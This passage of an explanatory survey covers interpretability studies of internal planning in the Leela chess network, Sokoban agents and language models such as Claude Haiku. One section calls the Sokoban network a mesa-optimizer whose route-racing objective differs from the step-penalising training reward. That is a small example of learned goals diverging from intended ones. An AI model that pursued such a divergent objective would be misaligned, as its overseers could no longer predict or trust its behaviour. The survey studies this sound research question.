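This result may not reflect a comparison between the two lines, because the probabilities must add up to one. If interference makes line B less attractive, line A's probability rises even if the network never compares them. The experiment shows that the network represents future squares from both lines in a single pass. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 handled the two lines separately, and concedes that the methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

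### Solutions that the final layer drops

Even if the network does look ahead within its layers, that calculation does not necessarily decide its move. Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what policy the network would produce if it stopped early. They disabled every layer after a chosen one and passed the result to the normal output. This policy is rated 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 just before the final layer. The final layer adds about 600 points, which brings the complete policy to 2268.

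But that layer also discards correct answers. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles, so forgetting is common in positions of this kind. In one example, Black can sacrifice the queen and checkmate with a rook on the next turn. The sacrifice has a probability of 57% just before the final layer but 36.0% in the output, slightly below the 36.1% for a pawn advance that loses the game.

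Look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. Patching the third move's landing square has an unusually large effect, and probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also tested forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the network ranked the right move first just before the final layer. Cutting the link between the third and first moves in the layer 12 head removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them. Cutting a backup link in layer 13 as well raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control. These figures are lower bounds on how often the right move's ranking depended on look-ahead, because the information may have other routes, but it is unclear whether the ranking depended on look-ahead in the remaining puzzles.

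Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test whether a preference for safe play was responsible, the researchers took scoring terms such as king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish and calculated how each layer's policy would change them on average. Later layers increasingly favour safety. The researchers then steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its moves. They chose the steering setting on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, and with it the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

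This is good evidence that caution suppresses many of the solutions, but steering does more than recover them, since the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved before. A bolder player will do better on puzzles full of sacrifices, whether or not it has calculated the sacrifices. With steering, the network gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that it used to solve.

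In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This comparison requires one step of explicit search, since someone must play each move on a board and run the network again, and it provides information that the single pass lacked. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, below the 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the average win probability is 75.6%.

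Leela's engine finds the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can search 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it can search 800. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution, so training would have rewarded the correct move if these positions had come up. The likely explanation is that caution helps in most games, and the network also applies it in rare positions where it loses. This seriously complicates predicting behaviour from a network's internals, because finding a learned algorithm, and even showing that it affects the output, doesn't establish that it determines the output.

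### Search, a remembered line, or heuristics

The network may be searching, since Cruz's competing lines suggest that it generates more than one continuation, and the heads that follow piece movements could help it judge where each leads. In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but also describes a simpler possibility in which the network follows one promising line and falls back on a safe move if the line looks bad. None of these experiments rules out this possibility, which would be look-ahead without search.

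Jenner also doubts that the network contains a general search that could be given a different goal. If Jenner is right, even a real search in Leela might not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues' guess that a strong chess network would have to learn something like tree search remains unconfirmed.

A commenter on Jenner's post proposed that the network remembers tactics that span several moves. For example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 often wins when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. This would explain much of the evidence. The pattern requires that the rook can reach h4 and that the file above it is clear, so information about those squares would flow to g6. A probe could also decode the rook's destination as part of the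 pattern.

Two results support this reading. Cruz composed positions in which two different first moves each lead to mate on the next turn. The Lichess puzzles contain no such positions, and the network sometimes missed both mates even when they were fairly simple. A sceptic of the look-ahead result tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. It found the first move in just over half, but it solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, and its estimated chance of winning was around 40% in the mates it solved and 30% in those it missed. A player who had calculated the mate would be far more confident. The natural reply is that composed problems are so hard that the network often finds the first move by luck, and the sceptic grants that the network may use some look-ahead as well as patterns.

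The network might also represent the squares involved in future moves without representing the moves themselves. Since d4 and h4 are in the same row, h4 is a natural square for the rook whatever happens next. A network that adds up many such features of the present board might settle on the knight move without calculating any sequence of moves. The missing effect of the opponent's reply fits this account well, because a calculation should include that reply. But a loose collection of features gives no obvious reason why one weight out of 1.5 million, linking exactly the right two squares, should matter so much.

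The most plausible account at present is that the network combines a large stock of tactical patterns with some shared machinery that connects a first move to its follow-up. Researchers could test whether it follows a line at all by overwriting its representation of the opponent's reply in positions where a different reply calls for a different follow-up. If it follows the line, the third move that the probe decodes should change to match, whereas features of the present board would stay the same. Cruz's probes can already decode the reply, which gives this experiment a starting point.

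A test for search needs three playable lines, which also avoids the problem of probabilities adding up to one. If researchers damage the representation of the best line, a network that compares lines should switch to the better of the other two, while a network that considers only one line and has a fallback should switch to a quiet move. Testing for memorization takes the most resources, because researchers must remove a tactic from the training games, train a new network and check whether it still finds the tactic. This is possible in principle because Leela's training data are public, but it would take far fewer resources in a smaller game such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which other researchers have found plan representations.

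## Planning learned by trial and error in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player on a small walled grid must push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box in a corner is stuck there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block the player from everything behind it. One push can therefore make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes apparent, and a player who always makes the push that looks best at the time will often fail. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level quickly as levels grow.

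The chess networks all learned from search, either by copying an engine's scores or by matching the moves an engine explored. The Sokoban agents in this section learned by trial and error from rewards alone, so any planning inside them must have come from that training.

### An agent with no planner and no model

A model, in this field, is whatever predicts what an action will do to the environment. Shannon's program had one, since it contained the rules of chess. Model-free training supplies no model and no planning procedure. The network sees the board, outputs a move and collects rewards, which in Guez, Mirza and colleagues' *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) were 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again and −0.01 for every step. After each move, training shifts the weights θ in the direction

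$$\big(G_t - v(h_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where h is everything the agent has seen so far, G is the reward that followed and v is the network's own value estimate. Moves that turned out better than expected become more likely. Nothing in the formula refers to plans.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It keeps a list of numbers in memory for each square of the board, and each layer updates a square's list mainly from the lists of its neighbours. The version that most later work examines has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. With i for the encoded board and s for the memory, this gives

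$$s_t = f_\theta\big(f_\theta\big(f_\theta(s_{t-1},\, i_t),\, i_t\big),\, i_t\big)$$

Each of the three passes is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation it started earlier.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from modest amounts of data and do better when it has more time. The DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 96% for a large ResNet (a deep network without memory) and 84% for an earlier agent with built-in machinery for simulating its future moves. When the DRC was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the gap for a smaller DRC was 33.5 points. The DRC's performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although its training levels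 had four.

In the most suggestive test, the researchers gave the trained agent time to think by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running on the same board. It then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler network with memory did not improve.

A feed-forward policy can't benefit from waiting, because the same board always produces the same output. The DRC can, so it blurs the distinction between direct and amortized optimizers, in which only direct optimizers turn extra computing time into better decisions. In a later replication, though, success fell slightly when the agent waited for more than 16 steps. Explicit search also solved more of the hardest levels. A program that combined tree search with a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a larger DRC alone solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

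None of this shows what the layers compute. Waiting might help for a simpler reason than planning, such as giving information time to spread across the board.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC of their own, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and examined its memory. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

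1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

This keeps the usual definition of planning but drops the requirement for an explicit world model.

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". Each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and has 160 weights, too few to work out a solution to the level by itself.

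The researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. For box pushes, the middle layer's probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the four directions. A probe given the raw board instead, including the eight surrounding squares, scored about 0.4. Together, the answers for all squares form a map of arrows that usually runs from boxes to targets.

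The plan seems to be a map rather than a list of moves. The researchers also trained much larger probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only moderately better than probes on the raw board. Researchers can therefore use probes to reject a hypothesis about how an agent plans, as well as to confirm one.

Changes in the map are evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, its network ran for 15 extra ticks, during which the decoded plan increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour. In some levels, the early map showed a box going down a short corridor where the agent could not get behind it to push, and a few ticks later it showed a longer route that worked. In others, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one going to a different target.

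The researchers hand-picked these examples in levels they designed, but they also ran a quantitative behavioural test. Each test level has a target at the mouth of a corridor with a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate point but blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but had to wait three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the long corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the plan for the near box changed once that path reached the entrance. A fixed rule of thumb probably wouldn't need more time for a longer corridor.

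### Steering the agent onto a worse route

To show that the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe learns a vector w for each answer k, and adding that vector to the memory g of a square at position (x, y) should make the network treat the answer as its own:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a vector for a direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

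| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors gave uneven results, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for the agent's path, presumably because any strong disturbance on the short route sometimes drives the agent off it. The trained vectors did far better and more consistently. The maps decoded after an edit also showed the long route, so the edit seems to have changed the plan and not just the next move.

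Edits to the agent's memory could help it as well as harm it. The agent failed all of another 200 corridor levels when it had no extra time to think before moving. Writing the correct arrow into its memory, such as one pointing into the corridor, had much the same effect as extra thinking time and could enable it to solve such levels.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a similar experiment on the hardest standard levels and got more mixed results. Their probe for box pushes was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan at a box's current square changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any of the three alternative directions that didn't obviously strand the box. For the agent's own movements, the corresponding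 figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

Edits that would have trapped a box against a wall tended to fail, and when the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The agent therefore steers toward an outcome and does not just follow a fixed route.

### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more levels the agent solved when it had to wait before acting. The two measures rose together, and copies with poorly formed plans gained little from waiting, as one would expect if the agent uses the time to work on its plan. This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve at once early in training.

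The agent also learned to give itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that their DRC often walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level, even though every step reduces the reward. The decoded plans were unusually poor when a circle began (an F1 of 51%, against 68% at comparable moments), and they improved about 60% faster per step during circles than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the circles.

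Training reinforced the agent's habit of delaying irreversible pushes because the delay led to more solved levels, without any separate reward for thinking.

### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network produces it. In their maps, Bush and colleagues saw routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, and compared this to bidirectional search. Searching from both ends is efficient because it greatly reduces the number of move sequences to examine. If each step offers b choices and the solution has d steps, a search from one end may examine about b^d sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle examine about 2b^(d/2). Sokoban suits this method because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points for the two searches.

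Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism the 2024 network uses to plan in its weights. The network's three layers have a total of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all of them and identified 59 as "path channels", which store future movements. For example, a high value at a square in a box-right channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen on the same square at different times.

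To check these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the channels directly also steered the agent better than the 2024 probes had, with success rates of 86.3% for box movements and 53.2% for the agent's own. The rate for the agent's movements is lower partly because the channels for them matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which also helps explain the poor result in 2024.

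Kernels, small grids of weights that a layer applies at every square, extend the routes in these channels. One set detects boxes and targets and marks the first squares of a route next to them. Another copies a mark to the neighbouring square in the direction of the push, or in the opposite direction for routes that grow backwards from a target. These kernels encode where a push will take a box, so they contain part of a model of the game, although nobody supplied one. Separate kernels allow turns, but with smaller weights, so a route continues straight unless something stops it.

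Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing through the obstacles. The kernels that extend a route can also carry a negative value back along it and erase the route. Where two routes would push the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

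### A route extended, blocked and replaced

The 2025 paper traces how these parts work in one level, a 20-by-20 grid. The box and the target are far apart, and the obvious route between them is a dead end.

At first, one route grows forwards from the box and another grows backwards from the target. The backward route reaches a junction where it can continue straight up the board or turn to the side. Because this route is built in reverse, extending it up the board represents the box moving down. The straight option has the larger weights, so the box-down channel is stronger at the junction and suppresses the alternative. The route continues up to a wall, turns, and follows a passage to a second wall.

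The second wall there produces a strong negative value in the box-right channel. Over the following ticks, this value spreads back along the passage and erases the route, and the box-down signal at the junction weakens. The side branch is no longer suppressed, so a new route grows along it, meets the route coming from the box and completes the plan.

To test whether the negative value was responsible, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values near the second wall positive. The network then kept the dead end and tried to join the two routes through the wall. They ran the same test on cases of apparent backtracking from 512 levels. Removing the negative value preserved the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

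### Does this count as search?

The DRC clearly performs a search-like computation internally, without an external search program. Whether this is search in the full sense depends on how the network chooses between plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not compare several plans and select the best one, because they could not find a value attached to each plan. The amount of waiting a level needed also did not match the number of positions that a standard search program examined on it.

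The 2025 paper concludes more boldly that the strengths of the path channels serve as a kind of value, and that the network is a working example of the mesa-optimizers Hubinger and colleagues had described. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it appears to, because the earlier work looked for complete plans with a score for each, while the competition found later takes place square by square between fragments of routes.

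But the strengths do not always favor the shorter route. The researchers gave the network two half-built routes in memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter. It chooses whichever route connects first and most strongly, although the training reward penalizes every step. Usually this makes no difference, because short routes tend to connect first.

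A race between routes at best loosely fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicit objective. The experiment is still a small, harmless example of the problem that worried them. Training rewarded quick solutions but produced a procedure that selects for something slightly different, and ordinary levels would rarely reveal the difference.

### Unfamiliar levels and other networks

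A planning procedure should still work after changes that would make memorized patterns fail. Bush and colleagues decoded sensible plans in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels with no agent to move anything. When they added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network dropped the route and formed another. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. In two of the five examples they show, the network kept the old plan, perhaps because it stops working on a route once the route is complete.

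The part of the DRC that chooses the final move accepts only one board size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes to test the network on larger boards. Without retraining, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 levels from the same collections that were no larger than those boards. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide and failed on all larger ones, however long it waited. The 2025 work explains that it failed because a route's signal fades as the route gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 squares, which is good evidence for this explanation.

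But their account is incomplete. They could not label 21 of the channels or explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Small changes to an obstacle sometimes change which plan the agent chooses, for no reason they could find. The main structures also appear in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points, so the procedure is not specific to one training run.

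All of those networks have a design that suits Sokoban unusually well. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and the game's rules are local, so a plan can grow from square to square just as a box moves. A network that writes text or controls a robot has no built-in layout that matches its task in this way. Bush and colleagues found weaker evidence of planning even in a simplified version of Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid. They could use probes to decode which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps, but they found little sign of a plan for the whole game and did not test whether editing the plan changed the agent's behaviour.

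The DRC also reuses its layers at every tick and keeps its memory between moves, which a standard transformer does not do within a forward pass. To test whether planning depends on this, Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth, as if the network computed the boxes' routes first and then the movements needed to carry them out. Editing the plan in the first block steered the agent in both kinds of level.

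The researchers call these results preliminary. They show the ResNet's plans forming in four levels, and in only two did it have a working plan by the tenth block. Unlike the DRC, the ResNet can't carry an unfinished plan over to the next move, so it has to start planning again from the new board each time.

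## Language models that choose a later word before writing it

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each forward pass gives probabilities for the next token. A short program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model's basic training is to predict the next token in existing text, so one might expect it to fit each word only to the words before it. Rhyming verse is hard to write that way, because the second line of a couplet has to make sense and also end in a particular sound. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no word fits both.

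### A rabbit at the end of the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, combining information about the rhyme and about carrots at the last word.

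To find it, they built a replacement for parts of the network out of 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to a recognizable concept, such as a word or a sound, and only a few are active at a time. They then traced how the features influence one another. The end of "grab it" activates features for the sound, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later make that word more likely. Because the trace describes the replacement and not Haiku, they checked it by changing the same features in Haiku.

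Suppressing "rabbit" changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" from another poem raised the probability of "green" as the last word. This second edit had an effect only at the line-break token.

The planned word also shapes the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which lead the model to write "like a". Without the "rabbit" features, the model doesn't write the comparison either.

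In a larger test, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem opens with the moon casting its gentle light, and the model's own second line ends in "night". With "green" added, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, the moon lit "the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the edit overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a sensible line that led up to the new ending. (One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.)

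Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the features in the other poems, or the model sometimes doesn't choose the word in advance. They also report that the tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successful ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts the result as evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead. That seems right, since a single clear case refutes such a view, but finding out how common planning is takes a different kind of study.

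### Why reading a future word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers have used the word "planning" too freely. Several earlier studies trained a probe to predict a later word from a model's activations and treated success as a sign of planning. But if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, even though the model only has to add two each time. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

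They therefore define latent planning, which takes place in a model's activations and not in its text, by what a representation causes. After reading n tokens, the model must have a representation of a later word or concept t that does two things:

1. It causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. This is forward planning.
2. It causes the model to write preceding text that makes room for t. This is backward planning.

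A model that completes "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the first condition. The second condition fails because the model would write the intervening word, "is", whatever the capital was. Haiku's "like a" satisfies the second condition because Haiku writes the phrase when "rabbit" is coming and omits it otherwise. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses almost the same criterion, requiring an early representation of the later word to influence all the tokens leading up to it.

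Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an earlier probing experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.6 and 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all. The words before the animal also show little preparation for it. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but "a small, curious" could introduce almost any animal.

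### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Their simplest test of real planning involves two words. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" before "accountant". The correct article depends on a word the model has not yet written.

Hanna and Ameisen tried this on five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". All five models did well when the answer was "a", which is much more common in English and needs no planning. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model was reliable, writing "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

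In a second task, a model reads that there were five dogs and four went away, and has to continue with "is" because the answer is one. The smaller models worked out the number correctly but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 8-billion-parameter model made no mistakes on this task, so the size at which planning becomes reliable depends on what the model has to plan. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features.

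To see how the models choose an article, the researchers used transcoders, which are helper networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as features. If h is the list of numbers entering that part, the transcoder computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where h̃′ approximates what that part of the layer would have produced. The list z has 163,840 entries, and training keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it most. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accountancy are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote "an".

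To test whether these features matter, Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in examples that a model had answered correctly, which made "an" less likely where it was the right answer. They also multiplied the features by five in examples that a model had got wrong, which greatly improved performance where "an" was right. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect when the answer was "a", presumably because a model needs the planned word only when it has to override the more common article.

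The interventions also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models have part of the mechanism even though they often fail. They have far fewer planning features active when they get "an" wrong than when they get it right, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model has many in both cases.

Planning features, such as the one for "accountant", seem to act mostly through other features that promote an article. If the "accountant" feature instead raised the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, this would not be planning in any interesting sense. To test for this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which left only direct effects. The effects became much weaker, and amplification did harm as often as good. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation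 is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the mechanism is similar.

### Couplets with little preparation

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the same models complete the couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting a matching vowel as a rhyme.

But these models mostly seem to choose the rhyme late, showing little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line ending become active, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line.

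To test for planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Backward planning would also require the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original lines and the lines written under steering, then had the model supply a new one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with both sets of lines, so the steering had changed the earlier words without making them lead up to the new rhyme any better.

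The largest model does show some planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" becomes active before the model writes "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote the whole phrase. The effect depended heavily on how strongly they activated the features.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more generous conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including the Qwen-3 family, and found evidence of planning in all of them. Instead of looking for features, they averaged a model's activations over many first lines that end in one sound, did the same for another sound, and took the difference:

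$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}}\big)$$

They added s to the activations at a single token at the end of the first line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "a bird's wing", and the model continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Their test of backward planning removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model complete the second line without steering. If the remaining words lead up to the rhyme, the model should often produce a word with the right sound even though it can no longer see the word it must rhyme with. All the models did so more often than chance, and for most of them, lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as well as ordinary lines led to the original one.

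The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues count any tendency above chance as planning, and they agree that planning is weaker in small models. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while comparing lines. Steering pushes the model toward the new rhyme whatever the line contains, so it may have hidden a small difference between the lines. But Maar and colleagues' test could pick up meaning as well as planning. An average over lines that end in "light", "night" and "bright" probably contains some information about light, and a line about light is likely to end in one of those words anyway. Their results on questions are harder to explain this way. When they steered the models toward an answer that begins with a consonant, all 23 wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer.

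### Where the plan is, and whether the model uses it

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished the information a probe can read from the information a model uses to produce the rhyme. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and focused on the line break, where Haiku's plan is located.

Probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than probes at the next few tokens, even though those tokens were closer to the rhyme. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead (the average distance to the rhyme) did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The line break's advantage grew with model size in all three model families.

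The researchers then tested for causation with activation patching, the method Jenner and colleagues used on Leela. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. If the copied activations contain the plan, a line that would have rhymed with "fright" should rhyme with "fear" instead. In one successful case, the line ended "someone would appear".

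Copying the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters. Copying them at layer 33 changed the rhyme in 63% of samples. In this model, the rhyme depends on the activations at the last word of the first line up to about layer 30, and on those at the line break after that. Five attention heads move most of the information from the word to the line break. Copying had no such effect in the smaller Gemma-3 models or in any Qwen3 or Llama-3 model, even though probes could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest model of each family. Size alone can't explain this, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is much larger than the Gemma model. Something about a family's design or training must matter too, but nobody has identified it.

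In the other models, copying the activations at the rhyme word itself often changed the rhyme. This doesn't establish that they plan, because replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" could also change the rhyme in a model that chose it only at the last moment. The Gemma-3 result doesn't establish planning by itself either, since Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme and not whether the earlier words prepared for it. Maar and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, having found that steering the same model at the line break also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 is therefore one of the closest open counterparts to Haiku. However, Ma and Rui's patching results rest on five pairs of prompts, and the 63% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

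### The same couplet in a larger model

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the rabbit couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

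The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version, took the difference Δ, and added it to the model's real activation h at the line break with a strength α:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled. Replacing the activation, which reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku, did nothing in Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the larger model's plan may be in a different layer or spread over several tokens. The experiment used only one couplet, and "like a" suits a mouse as well as a rabbit. It therefore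 supports forward planning in the larger model but hardly tests backward planning.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, reports related evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, the model had a representation of soccer just before it answered. When the researchers replaced this with a representation of rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The answer was a single word, though, so the model had no earlier text to arrange around it.

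### A goal at the end of a line

Writing "like a" because it leads to "rabbit" has the form of goal-directed choice. Haiku represents the ending first and then produces words that reach it. If researchers change the ending, Haiku writes different words that lead to the new one, much as the Sokoban agent forms a new route around a new wall. It does this without an external search program.

It is less clear whether anything like a search happens inside the model. Haiku represents both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and it uses "habit" when researchers suppress "rabbit". But nobody has shown that it works out a line for each word and compares the results, and it may just use the more strongly activated word. *Before the Choice* (2026) urges similar caution about evidence that models retain information about correct continuations they don't use. A model might have worked out where each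 option leads, but its activations might also just reflect the task's structure, or the probe itself might have computed the answer.

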